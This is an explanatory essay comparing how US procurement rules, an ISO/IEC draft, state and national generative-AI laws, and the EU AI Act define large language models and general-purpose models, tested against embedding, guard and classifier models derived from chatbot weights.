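# How laws and standards define a large language model, and what falls outside

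## Language models and the models built from their weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Lawmakers, standards bodies and the companies themselves have written rules for the models under several names: large language model, generative AI, foundation model, general-purpose AI model and frontier model. These terms overlap but are not equivalent, because some are defined by what the model produces, some by how many tasks it can do, and some by how much computation went into training it.

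A large chatbot model meets most of these definitions at once. The hard cases come from reusing weights, the numbers a language model learns in training. Developers often turn them into systems that don't write text, such as search tools, filters for dangerous requests, and programs that sort job applications. How a rule treats such a system depends on what the developer changed.

### What a language model computes

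In *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used university textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish two senses of "language model". In everyday use, the term means an assistant that holds conversations, while in the technical sense it means a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Chatbots generate all their text by drawing one word according to these probabilities, adding it to the string and running the model again on the longer string.

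Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so each Qwen3 prediction is a list of 151,669 probabilities that add up to one.

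Pre-training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. They are loosely called weights because most of them are weights. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. If that token is "all", the penalty is about 0.8 for a probability of 0.44 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already there as the correct answer. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, a term that also appears in the legal definitions. The resulting model is the base model.

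The textbook sets no minimum size for a "large" language model. It mentions many layers, many parameters and very large amounts of text, and gives a range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. The Qwen3 models have from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and their developers call the whole series large language models.

Decoders, the design behind GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, use the write-and-repeat loop and compute each prediction from the earlier tokens only. Developers train encoders, of which BERT is the best known, by blanking out words and having the model recover them from the words on both sides. An encoder outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin note that people do not use encoders to generate text. People more often fine-tune them, or train them further on labelled examples, to make classifiers. Jurafsky and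 Martin count both designs as language models, along with the encoder-decoder, a hybrid used for jobs like translation.

For some years, developers generally used decoders to write text and encoders to sort and search it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Qwen3 Embedding* that before large language models, most developers of search models started from encoders like BERT. Now the weights behind a chatbot can also be used for search, which makes the two uses harder to distinguish under a rule that assumes a "language model" writes text.

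### Estimating the training compute

Several definitions depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a standard decoder there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six counts the operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Roughly one multiplication and one addition happen as the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and about four more operations happen as the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter (the backward pass). The formula ignores the work that grows with the length of the input, but that work is small for most large models.

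The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt this estimate, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan and colleagues, and work it through for a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines leave the model unnamed, but the figures are those of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3.

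Which parameters are included in P matters at this size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a vector, whereas the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists Qwen3-0.6B at 440,467,456 parameters. That count omits the table's roughly 155 million parameters, 1,024 for each of 151,669 tokens. Using the smaller count in the formula lowers the answer to about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP.

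The same training run falls above or below 10²³, a threshold the European Commission uses, depending on which parameters are counted. The Commission's formula specifies total parameters, which gives 1.3 × 10²³. But the Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and the smaller figure is only 27% below the larger one, so the second digit deserves little weight.

### One set of weights, several models

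A decoder has three parts. An input table turns tokens into vectors. A stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-0.6B, transforms those vectors, with each position drawing on the positions before it. The output head turns the final vector into token probabilities. In Qwen3-0.6B, it turns 1,024 numbers into 151,669 scores. The layers produce most of the representation of what a text is about, so it is useful to keep them and change what comes after them.

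Of the ways to build a new model from a language model's weights, turning it into a chat model changes the least. In instruction tuning, the developer continues the next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, the training data pair a better answer with a worse one, and training makes the better one more probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For its smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen team replaced much of this training with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. All of this training changes only the values of the weights. The architecture, including the output head, stays the same, and the model still outputs a probability for every token.

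An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so that a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. The developer adds an end marker to the text, runs the model, and takes the last layer's vector at that marker, without using the output head. Each position in a decoder draws only on earlier ones, so only the end marker's position can reflect the entire text.

Pre-training does nothing in particular to make such vectors comparable, so a second round of training follows, on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, use a standard contrastive loss:

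$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(q,n)/\tau}}$$

Here q is the query, d⁺ is the matching document, and n runs over documents that do not match. The function s is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ is a constant, set to 0.02 in their experiments. Because τ is so small, if the right document scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0.7, the gap of 0.1 becomes a ratio of e⁵, about 150 to 1. Lowering the loss makes the vectors of matching texts more similar and those of non-matching texts less similar.

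Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that an embedding model built from a language model gets nearly all of its useful knowledge from that base model. Embedding models of the BERT type benefit from a long preliminary round of contrastive training on huge numbers of text pairs, but the team found that this round did little to improve Mistral-7B, a decoder from the French company Mistral AI. They conclude that generating text and embedding it are "two sides of the same coin". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one comparison, though the comparison does suggest that most of the ability was already in the weights.

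Turning a language model into an embedding model does not always remove the output head's weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, the head and the input table share the same weights, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, so an embedding model with this design still contains every weight that token prediction needs. In Qwen3-8B they are separate, and dropping the head removes about 620 million weights. These facts don't show how well an embedding model would write if someone used its head again, because contrastive training has changed the layers underneath.

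One of the two ways to make a classifier from a language model keeps the head that predicts the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of prompting a model to state the sentiment of a sentence about liking Jackie Chan, then checking whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next token. Alibaba's Qwen3 rerankers, which judge whether a document answers a query, do the same with "yes" and "no". They are built from the same base models as the Qwen3 embedding models and still predict tokens, although the surrounding software uses only the predictions for those two words.

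The other way is to replace the head, the layer that scores the whole vocabulary. The developer substitutes a small new layer with one output per label and trains it on labelled examples, usually together with some or all of the layers below. For a model whose final vector has 4,096 numbers, a two-label head needs 8,192 weights, about one-millionth of the total in a model with 8 billion parameters. Despite this small change, the model can now return only scores for the two labels.

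A reward model has a single output, a score for how good an answer is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace a language model's head with a layer that maps the last token's vector to one number, then train the model on pairs of answers in which one beat the other. In its basic form the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing answers and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.13 if the winning answer scores 2 points higher than the losing one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The guide's sample code gets the new head by loading Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with the number of labels set to one. The same code gives a two-label classifier if that number is set to two.

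Developers use reward models mostly to train other models, so the public rarely encounters one. A guard model runs alongside a chatbot in operation and checks prompts and answers against a safety policy. Guard models are named for this job, and their construction varies. A guard model can keep the output head and write its verdict, or have a new head that returns labels. It can also serve as a reward model without any change to its weights. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's guard model supplied the reward for training a chat model, Qwen3-4B. With the guard's verdict as the only reward, the chat model learned to refuse 96.6% of test prompts in its ordinary mode, up from 12.9%. When the team added a separate reward model for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%.

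### The four test models

Four models serve as test cases for the definitions. Three are real, and anyone can download them. The fourth is hypothetical, but any competent software firm could build it.

| | Model | Starting weights | Who changed them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B, from Alibaba | Alibaba | a vector of up to 1,024 numbers |
| B | e5-mistral-7b-instruct | Mistral-7B, from Mistral AI | Microsoft | a vector |
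| C | Qwen3Guard, Generative and Stream forms | Qwen3 models, from Alibaba | Alibaba | a written verdict, or label probabilities |
| D | CV-screening classifier (invented) | an open model with 8 billion parameters | a software firm that did not train the base | scores for two labels |

Alibaba published test model A in June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on about 150 million text pairs written by a larger Qwen3 model, then on about 12 million selected pairs, and finally merged several saved versions of the weights. This further training was substantial, but far short of 36 trillion tokens. A newer related model handles images as well as text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports a mean score of 67.9 on a multilingual text benchmark for the newer model's 8-billion-parameter version, slightly below the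 70.6 of the text-only model of the same size.

Test model B involved far less training. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 1.8 million examples, in a single pass of under 1,000 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generated 500,000 of the examples. The team used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. At the setting they chose (rank 16), the addition to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. B is a useful test because one company paid for the pre-training and another made the embedding model.

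Test model C comes in two forms, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The Qwen team made Generative Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning Qwen3 chat models on more than 1.19 million samples. It takes a safety policy and a conversation as input and writes out a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category of harm and, when checking an answer, whether the chatbot refused. Stream Qwen3Guard instead has classification heads on the last layer, one set for the user's prompt and one for the chatbot's answer. It labels each token as the chatbot produces it, so the surrounding software can stop an answer before it is finished.

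The two forms do nearly the same job about equally well. On English tests of chatbot answers, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter versions average F1 scores (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 83.9 for Generative and 81.1 for Stream. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the team used the better of a strict and a loose setting for each test. A definition that depends on generating text could therefore cover one form and exclude the other, even though a customer would regard them as interchangeable.

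A hypothetical software firm builds test model D from an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. It replaces the chat model's output head with one that produces only two labels, "invite" and "do not invite", so the model can no longer write text. The firm then trains the model on past job applications.

Some rules apply to AI models and others to AI systems. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act (text at *AI Act Documents*), a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Few legal texts define "AI model" on its own terms, so the border between the two is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and the model plus its interface and other components as the system. Under this proposal, test model D is the file of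 weights with its two-label head, and the website where recruiters upload CVs and read the scores is part of a system.

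## Definitions that name large language models or generative AI

Two texts from 2025 define "large language model" (LLM), but they differ on whether the term covers models that process text but don't generate it. A US executive order on government purchasing limits the term to models that answer users in natural language. A draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary standard, defines it broadly enough to include some models that only sort or search text. Laws on generative AI in California, China and South Korea don't use the term and instead depend on whether a system can produce content, which may be words, pictures or sound.

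### The executive order: a model that answers prompts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies only to LLMs that federal agencies buy, whose developers must have followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into an LLM's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

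Section 2(c) of the order describes an LLM as "a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that let it "generate natural-language responses to user prompts". The order does not define "generative AI", "vast" or "prompt".

In practice, the requirement to produce responses decides most cases. Chat models easily meet it. A base model probably does too, because it continues whatever text a user types, and the continuation of a question is often an answer. An encoder such as BERT does not meet it, because it outputs vectors. A former chat model whose output head now returns only label scores does not meet it either, even if 99.9% of its weights are unchanged.

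The definition does not fit well with the complaints that open the order. Two of the three examples of ideological bias in section 1 concern images. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, and in the other, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people. A model that only makes images gives no natural-language responses, so it is not an LLM under section 2(c). For such models, the order only instructs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, to list factors that agencies should weigh when deciding whether to apply the principles.

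### The draft standard: a model that encodes language

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. A joint committee has drafted an amendment that adds terms for generative AI to their 2022 AI vocabulary. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes an LLM as a machine learning model that has "a large number of parameters", "encodes the functioning of natural language" and helps with a variety of language-processing tasks. Text generation appears only in a note of examples, alongside summarisation, translation and classification.

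| Element | Executive Order 14319 | ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | generative AI model | machine learning model |
| Training data | vast and diverse | no condition |
| Parameters | no condition | a large number |
| What the model does | answers user prompts in natural language | encodes how natural language works |
| Range of tasks | no condition | a variety of language tasks |
| Must it write text? | yes | no |

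The difference is clearest with BERT, which fits the draft definition reasonably well but is plainly outside the order's. Its larger version has about 340 million parameters. BERT learned the patterns of language in training, and developers adapt it to many language tasks.

The draft also mentions embeddings, in a clause on retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use facts it did not learn in training. The software may first have to turn the question into a vector to search a database. The drafters give "an embedding generated by an LLM" as one way to do this. A vector is not a natural-language response, so a model that produces only vectors could not be an LLM under the order.

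This does not make every classifier or embedding model an LLM in the ISO/IEC sense. The note on classification may only describe one use of a general model, since a chat model can classify text when asked. A model with a two-label head performs a single task, which is hard to reconcile with "a variety" of tasks. An embedding model fits better because the same vectors can be used for search, matching and clustering. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks.

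The draft defines generative AI separately from LLMs, and its LLM entry mentions neither "generative AI" nor "generative AI system". It defines a generative AI system as an AI system based on techniques and models "that aim to generate new content". New content includes new ways of expressing existing information, so a program that summarises reports qualifies. "Generative AI" is defined as a field of research and development. The web shop that sells the Slovenian edition describes LLMs as "designed to process and generate natural language", although the draft definition does not require an LLM to generate anything.

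The wording could still change. National standards bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and ISO/IEC's project record lists the amendment at stage 40.60, close of voting, since 18 November 2025. The European edition, which ISO/IEC are processing in parallel, is listed as unpublished, with a publication date of 17 March 2027. According to its cover, the draft should not be referred to as an international standard before publication. ISO/IEC's records show that a second amendment to the same vocabulary, titled only "Amendment 2", entered the committee's work programme on 26 October 2025.

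An ISO/IEC definition is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. The order's definition already has legal consequences because OMB has based purchasing rules on it.

### What agencies must require when they buy an LLM

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued those rules on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the order's definition of an LLM in a footnote and applies the rules to any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it.

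Whether the rules apply to a derived model depends on what an agency procures. Suppose an agency buys a chat model and replaces its output head to make a classifier for benefit claims. The rules apply because the agency procured an LLM. If it instead buys an identical classifier ready-made, the rules for LLMs do not apply automatically, because the model it procures cannot answer prompts.

Every solicitation or order for an LLM issued since the memo's date must include contract terms on compliance with the two principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which must include a way for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

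Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment. This gives them grounds to end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency ends the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to correct the violation, the executive order requires the vendor to pay the decommissioning costs.

At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for:

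- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Vought lets agencies ask for more information where the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model directly. The optional items include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), results of bias tests, any training done abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and any filters, classifiers or other controls a reseller has added. Agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

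These rules do not cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. They also exclude AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration while doing other work. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that the rules are too weak to achieve their aim. Most of the large developers already had federal contracts when the memo appeared. Elon Musk's xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model at $0.42 per agency. That contract could run into 2027 on its old terms. Hickok also objects that vendors test their own models, that no rule sets how detailed a model card must be, and that vendors need not disclose the outside datasets and tools used to build a model.

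The criticism of the cards is persuasive because the memo describes what they often contain but requires none of it. Hickok's complaint that user feedback goes to the vendor rather than the government is less persuasive, because agencies must also set up their own reporting procedures. But those procedures serve agency staff, so a member of the public who gets a bad answer from a government chatbot may still be able to report it only to the vendor.

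### Embedded, free, small and other models

Agencies often buy an LLM unintentionally, as a feature of other software. They must still request information about how the developer built and runs the LLM. How much they receive will depend on the supply chain, because a reseller may know little about a model that another company trained. The importance of each principle can also vary by product. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality.

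A footnote says agencies need not apply the requirements to an LLM acquired under "a free, open-source license", although they should set up procedures for checking such a model against the principles before use. An agency that downloads Qwen3 under its Apache 2.0 licence would seem to qualify. A vendor that charges for a product containing Qwen3 has a weaker claim to the exception because the agency acquires the product under a paid contract, but the footnote does not address that case.

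"Small language model" appears once, in the guidance on models that agencies develop themselves. Vought expects agencies to document such models as they would an LLM, covering training, evaluations, built-in controls and the handling of user feedback, so the distinction doesn't matter there. The guidance on purchases doesn't mention small models. A vendor might argue that its "small" model is therefore exempt, but that argument looks weak because the order's definition sets no minimum number of parameters.

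The memo's largest gap concerns "AI models other than LLMs". Trump's order asked OMB for factors to help agencies decide whether to apply the principles to such models, and the memo's main text refers agencies to an appendix for those factors. The appendix has one sentence on the subject. It covers "other types of generative AI capabilities", such as image, voice and multimodal generation, and tells agencies to use the guidance for their documentation requirements where practicable.

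The appendix does not address models that generate nothing, such as embedding models or CV classifiers. An agency that buys one may add the contract terms if it decides they should apply, but it has no factors to guide that decision. This omission seems strange, because a classifier that ranks applicants or flags documents could encode an ideological preference quite effectively without generating text, and its users would have less evidence to help them notice it.

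### From the definition to a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, spent most of 2026 turning these policies into a standard clause. Its March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, copied the LLM definition from the executive order. But the draft clause applied to contracts for "AI capabilities" in general, a term it did not define.

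The June draft was much narrower. As Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, it applied only if an LLM would process government data, and it exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors. It mentioned embeddings only as one way a contractor's own material might reach the LLM, so it treated them as data rather than as the output of a model that might need its own rules.

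GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, reversed the word-processor exemption. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document or productivity tools among the products the clause covers. The clause applies only if LLM functionality is "a material feature" of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. It does not apply if the contractor uses the LLM only on its internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's LLM features and those features process no government data.

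This approach depends more on what the whole product does than on how any one model is designed. For example, a search tool for government files might combine an embedding model, which finds the documents, with a chat model that summarises them. The chat model would bring the product under the clause. Without the chat model, the vendor could argue that the product has no LLM functionality, at least if "LLM" keeps the meaning it had in the March draft.

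GSA also softened the principles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, and so has the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM accurate and objective when users ask for facts. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests and can suspend the model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

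GSA and OMB treat open models differently. GSA distinguishes fully open models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and data, from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights but not the training code and data. Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down the supply chain for fully open models, but Will reports that open-weight models get no such exception. Alibaba has released Qwen3's weights under an open-source licence but not its training data. An agency could therefore download Qwen3 under OMB's exception, but a contractor supplying it would not qualify for GSA's exception.

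The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's published regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

### Laws that define generative AI

US federal bodies defined generative AI before they defined LLMs. In its voluntary 2024 risk guidance for generative AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The order defined generative AI as the class of models that emulate the structure and characteristics of input data to produce "derived synthetic content".

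California's Assembly Bill 2013, which the governor approved on 28 September 2024, uses nearly the same words. Its definition, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110*, covers AI that "can generate derived synthetic content" resembling its training data in structure and characteristics. The law's examples of such content are text, images, video and audio. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers who offer such a system to the public in California to post a summary of their training data online, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

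An embedding vector does not fit this definition well. Although it is derived from a text, it doesn't resemble the texts the model learned from, and nobody reads it. The case for including a classifier's output is slightly stronger, since its labels imitate those in its training examples. But every example in the law is something that people read, watch or listen to, and a court would have to interpret "content" very broadly to include a probability such as 0.83.

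California's definition depends on what a system "can" do, which matters for models that keep their output head. The ISO/IEC draft covers systems that aim to create content, and a product built around a Qwen3 reranker does not have that aim. But the reranker still predicts tokens and might write a paragraph if someone ran it differently, so California's definition is more likely to cover it. A developer could argue that the relevant system is the finished product, which produces only a relevance score.

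The law also covers companies that change someone else's model. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for public use. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines a substantial modification as an update to a generative AI system that materially changes its functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that a service provider who fine-tunes an existing generative model could have to comply. That is clear enough if the result is another chatbot. If the result is a classifier, the developer has changed the functionality of a generative system, but the product it offers to the public is no longer generative. The disclosure duty probably does not apply in that case, because it concerns generative systems that people can use.

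California's AI Transparency Act uses a nearly identical definition, but a company is a "covered provider" only if its generative system has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*. Covered providers must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio from their own systems and must put hidden markers in that content. These duties don't apply to text, so a popular chatbot that produces only text is a generative AI system under the Act, but its provider has almost no content to mark.

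China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, define generative AI technology more simply, as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The content need not resemble the training data. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and label certain generated content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

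South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its definition of generative AI is close to California's and covers AI systems that imitate the structure and characteristics of input data to generate text, sound, images, video and other outputs. Businesses that offer products based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output as AI-generated. The labelling duty suggests that the legislature had in mind outputs that people might mistake for human work. "Other outputs" could in theory include a vector or a score, but labelling either as AI-generated would make little sense.

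### What "large" measures

No definition here has a numerical threshold for the size of a language model. The executive order requires "vast" and "diverse" training data but sets no condition on the model's own size. The ISO/IEC draft requires a large number of parameters, and a note adds only that LLMs "can" use large amounts of data and need significant computation to train. The laws on generative AI set no size condition for models, and California's figure of one million is a number of people.

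The same model can therefore be large in one sense and small in the other. Qwen3-0.6B learned from a vast amount of text, but it has only about 1/400 as many parameters as the biggest Qwen3. Since the draft has no minimum, Alibaba can still call the model large. Conversely, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on court judgments would easily meet the draft's condition on parameters, but its data might not be diverse enough for the order.

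The order can be read to treat a fine-tuned chat model as an LLM even if the company that fine-tuned it used only a few thousand examples, which is not a vast dataset. The order refers to the datasets that enable a model to answer prompts, and a fine-tuned model gets most of that ability from the original developer's pre-training.

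## Definitions based on generality: foundation models and general-purpose AI models

Another group of definitions depends on how many different tasks a model can do. "Foundation model" began as a research term in 2021 and now appears in California law. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model", has more legal weight because companies that release such a model in the EU have had duties on documentation, copyright and training data since August 2025.

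### From Stanford to the AI Act

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Only GPT-3 writes text, but BERT and CLIP, which produce vectors, also fit the definition because developers could adapt them to many tasks.

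The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no category for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model like GPT-3 has no single purpose. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT launched, the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models. To count as one, a model had to be "designed for generality of output". In the final Act of 2024, negotiators renamed the category "general-purpose AI models" and replaced the condition about design with one about ability. A model now qualifies if it "displays significant generality", regardless of what its developer intended.

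### What Article 3(63) requires

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a general-purpose AI model. The model must display significant generality, it must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems or applications.

The Act defines neither "significant generality" nor "competently". "Competently" presumably excludes a small model that attempts any request but fails at most of them. "Capable" matters more for specialised products, because it makes the definition depend on what the model can do, even if the company sells it for one purpose. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Commission's guidelines, the rules cover a general-purpose model however people eventually use it.

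The sentence also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", but the word "including" comes first, so self-supervised training is usual but not required. An equally versatile model trained entirely on labelled examples would still be covered.

The definition applies however the model reaches the market. Recital 97 lists several ways, including software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers), downloads and physical copies. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

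The recitals of the EU AI Act explain the law but do not add binding rules to it. According to recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 describes large generative models as "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can produce flexible content for many different tasks.

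The two recitals give different answers for a derived model. The CV-screening classifier (test model D) has about 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them from self-supervised training on a very large amount of text. Read literally, recital 98 makes it general, although it can only sort applications into two groups. Recital 99 does not support that result, because the classifier generates no content. The binding text must settle the matter, and it requires a wide range of distinct tasks, which a model with two possible outputs hardly performs.

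### The Commission's test

Article 3(63) contains no number, so a company may struggle to tell whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an "indicative criterion" with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

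"Text" includes computer code, and "audio" includes speech.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The threshold roughly matches the model in recital 98. By the usual formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²³

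Qwen3-0.6B has fewer than a billion parameters but passes, on the Commission's way of counting, because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

In its spring 2025 consultation, the European Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. It raised the figure after reconsidering its list of example models. Academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained the models below 10²³ FLOP only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

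The Commission included models that generate text or speech because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included those that take text as input because a user can describe almost any picture, which makes them flexible enough for many tasks.

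BERT, one of the original foundation models, fails both parts of the test. It does not generate text, and Google trained the larger version, which has 340 million parameters, on at most about 130 billion tokens. That works out to less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, several hundred times below the threshold.

The European Commission notes in its FAQ on the guidelines that the test is "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that passes is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails is general-purpose because it has those qualities. Article 3(63) does not mention generation, so the provider of a very versatile embedding model could not rely on the type of output alone to argue that the model falls outside the definition.

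### Narrow models above the threshold

Most of the Commission's worked examples concern models trained for a single task with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Such a model is not a general-purpose AI model if it can do only that task.

| The model's one job | Does it pass the test? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| transcribing speech | yes | it generates text |
| reading text aloud | yes | it generates speech |
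| making music from text prompts and lyrics | yes | sung lyrics are speech |
| making sound effects | yes | it can produce speech, though of poor quality |
| raising the resolution of images | yes | it generates images |
| filling in damaged parts of images | yes | it generates images |
| playing chess or video games | no | none of the listed outputs |
| modelling weather or physical systems | no | none of the listed outputs |

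Six of the eight models pass the test but still fall outside the definition, so the "exceptional" case seems fairly common for specialised models. The two image-editing examples fit the test badly because it covers models that make images from text, and a tool that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. They fall outside the definition either way, but the Commission seems to have applied its own criterion loosely.

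Two further examples concern ordinary text models. One was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources, and the Commission considers it "likely" to be general-purpose. The other was trained with 10²² FLOP and cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, so it falls outside the definition on both compute and capability. A model trained with 10²² FLOP that was good at many tasks would be harder to classify. Such models should become more common as training methods improve, and only the exception would bring them within the definition.

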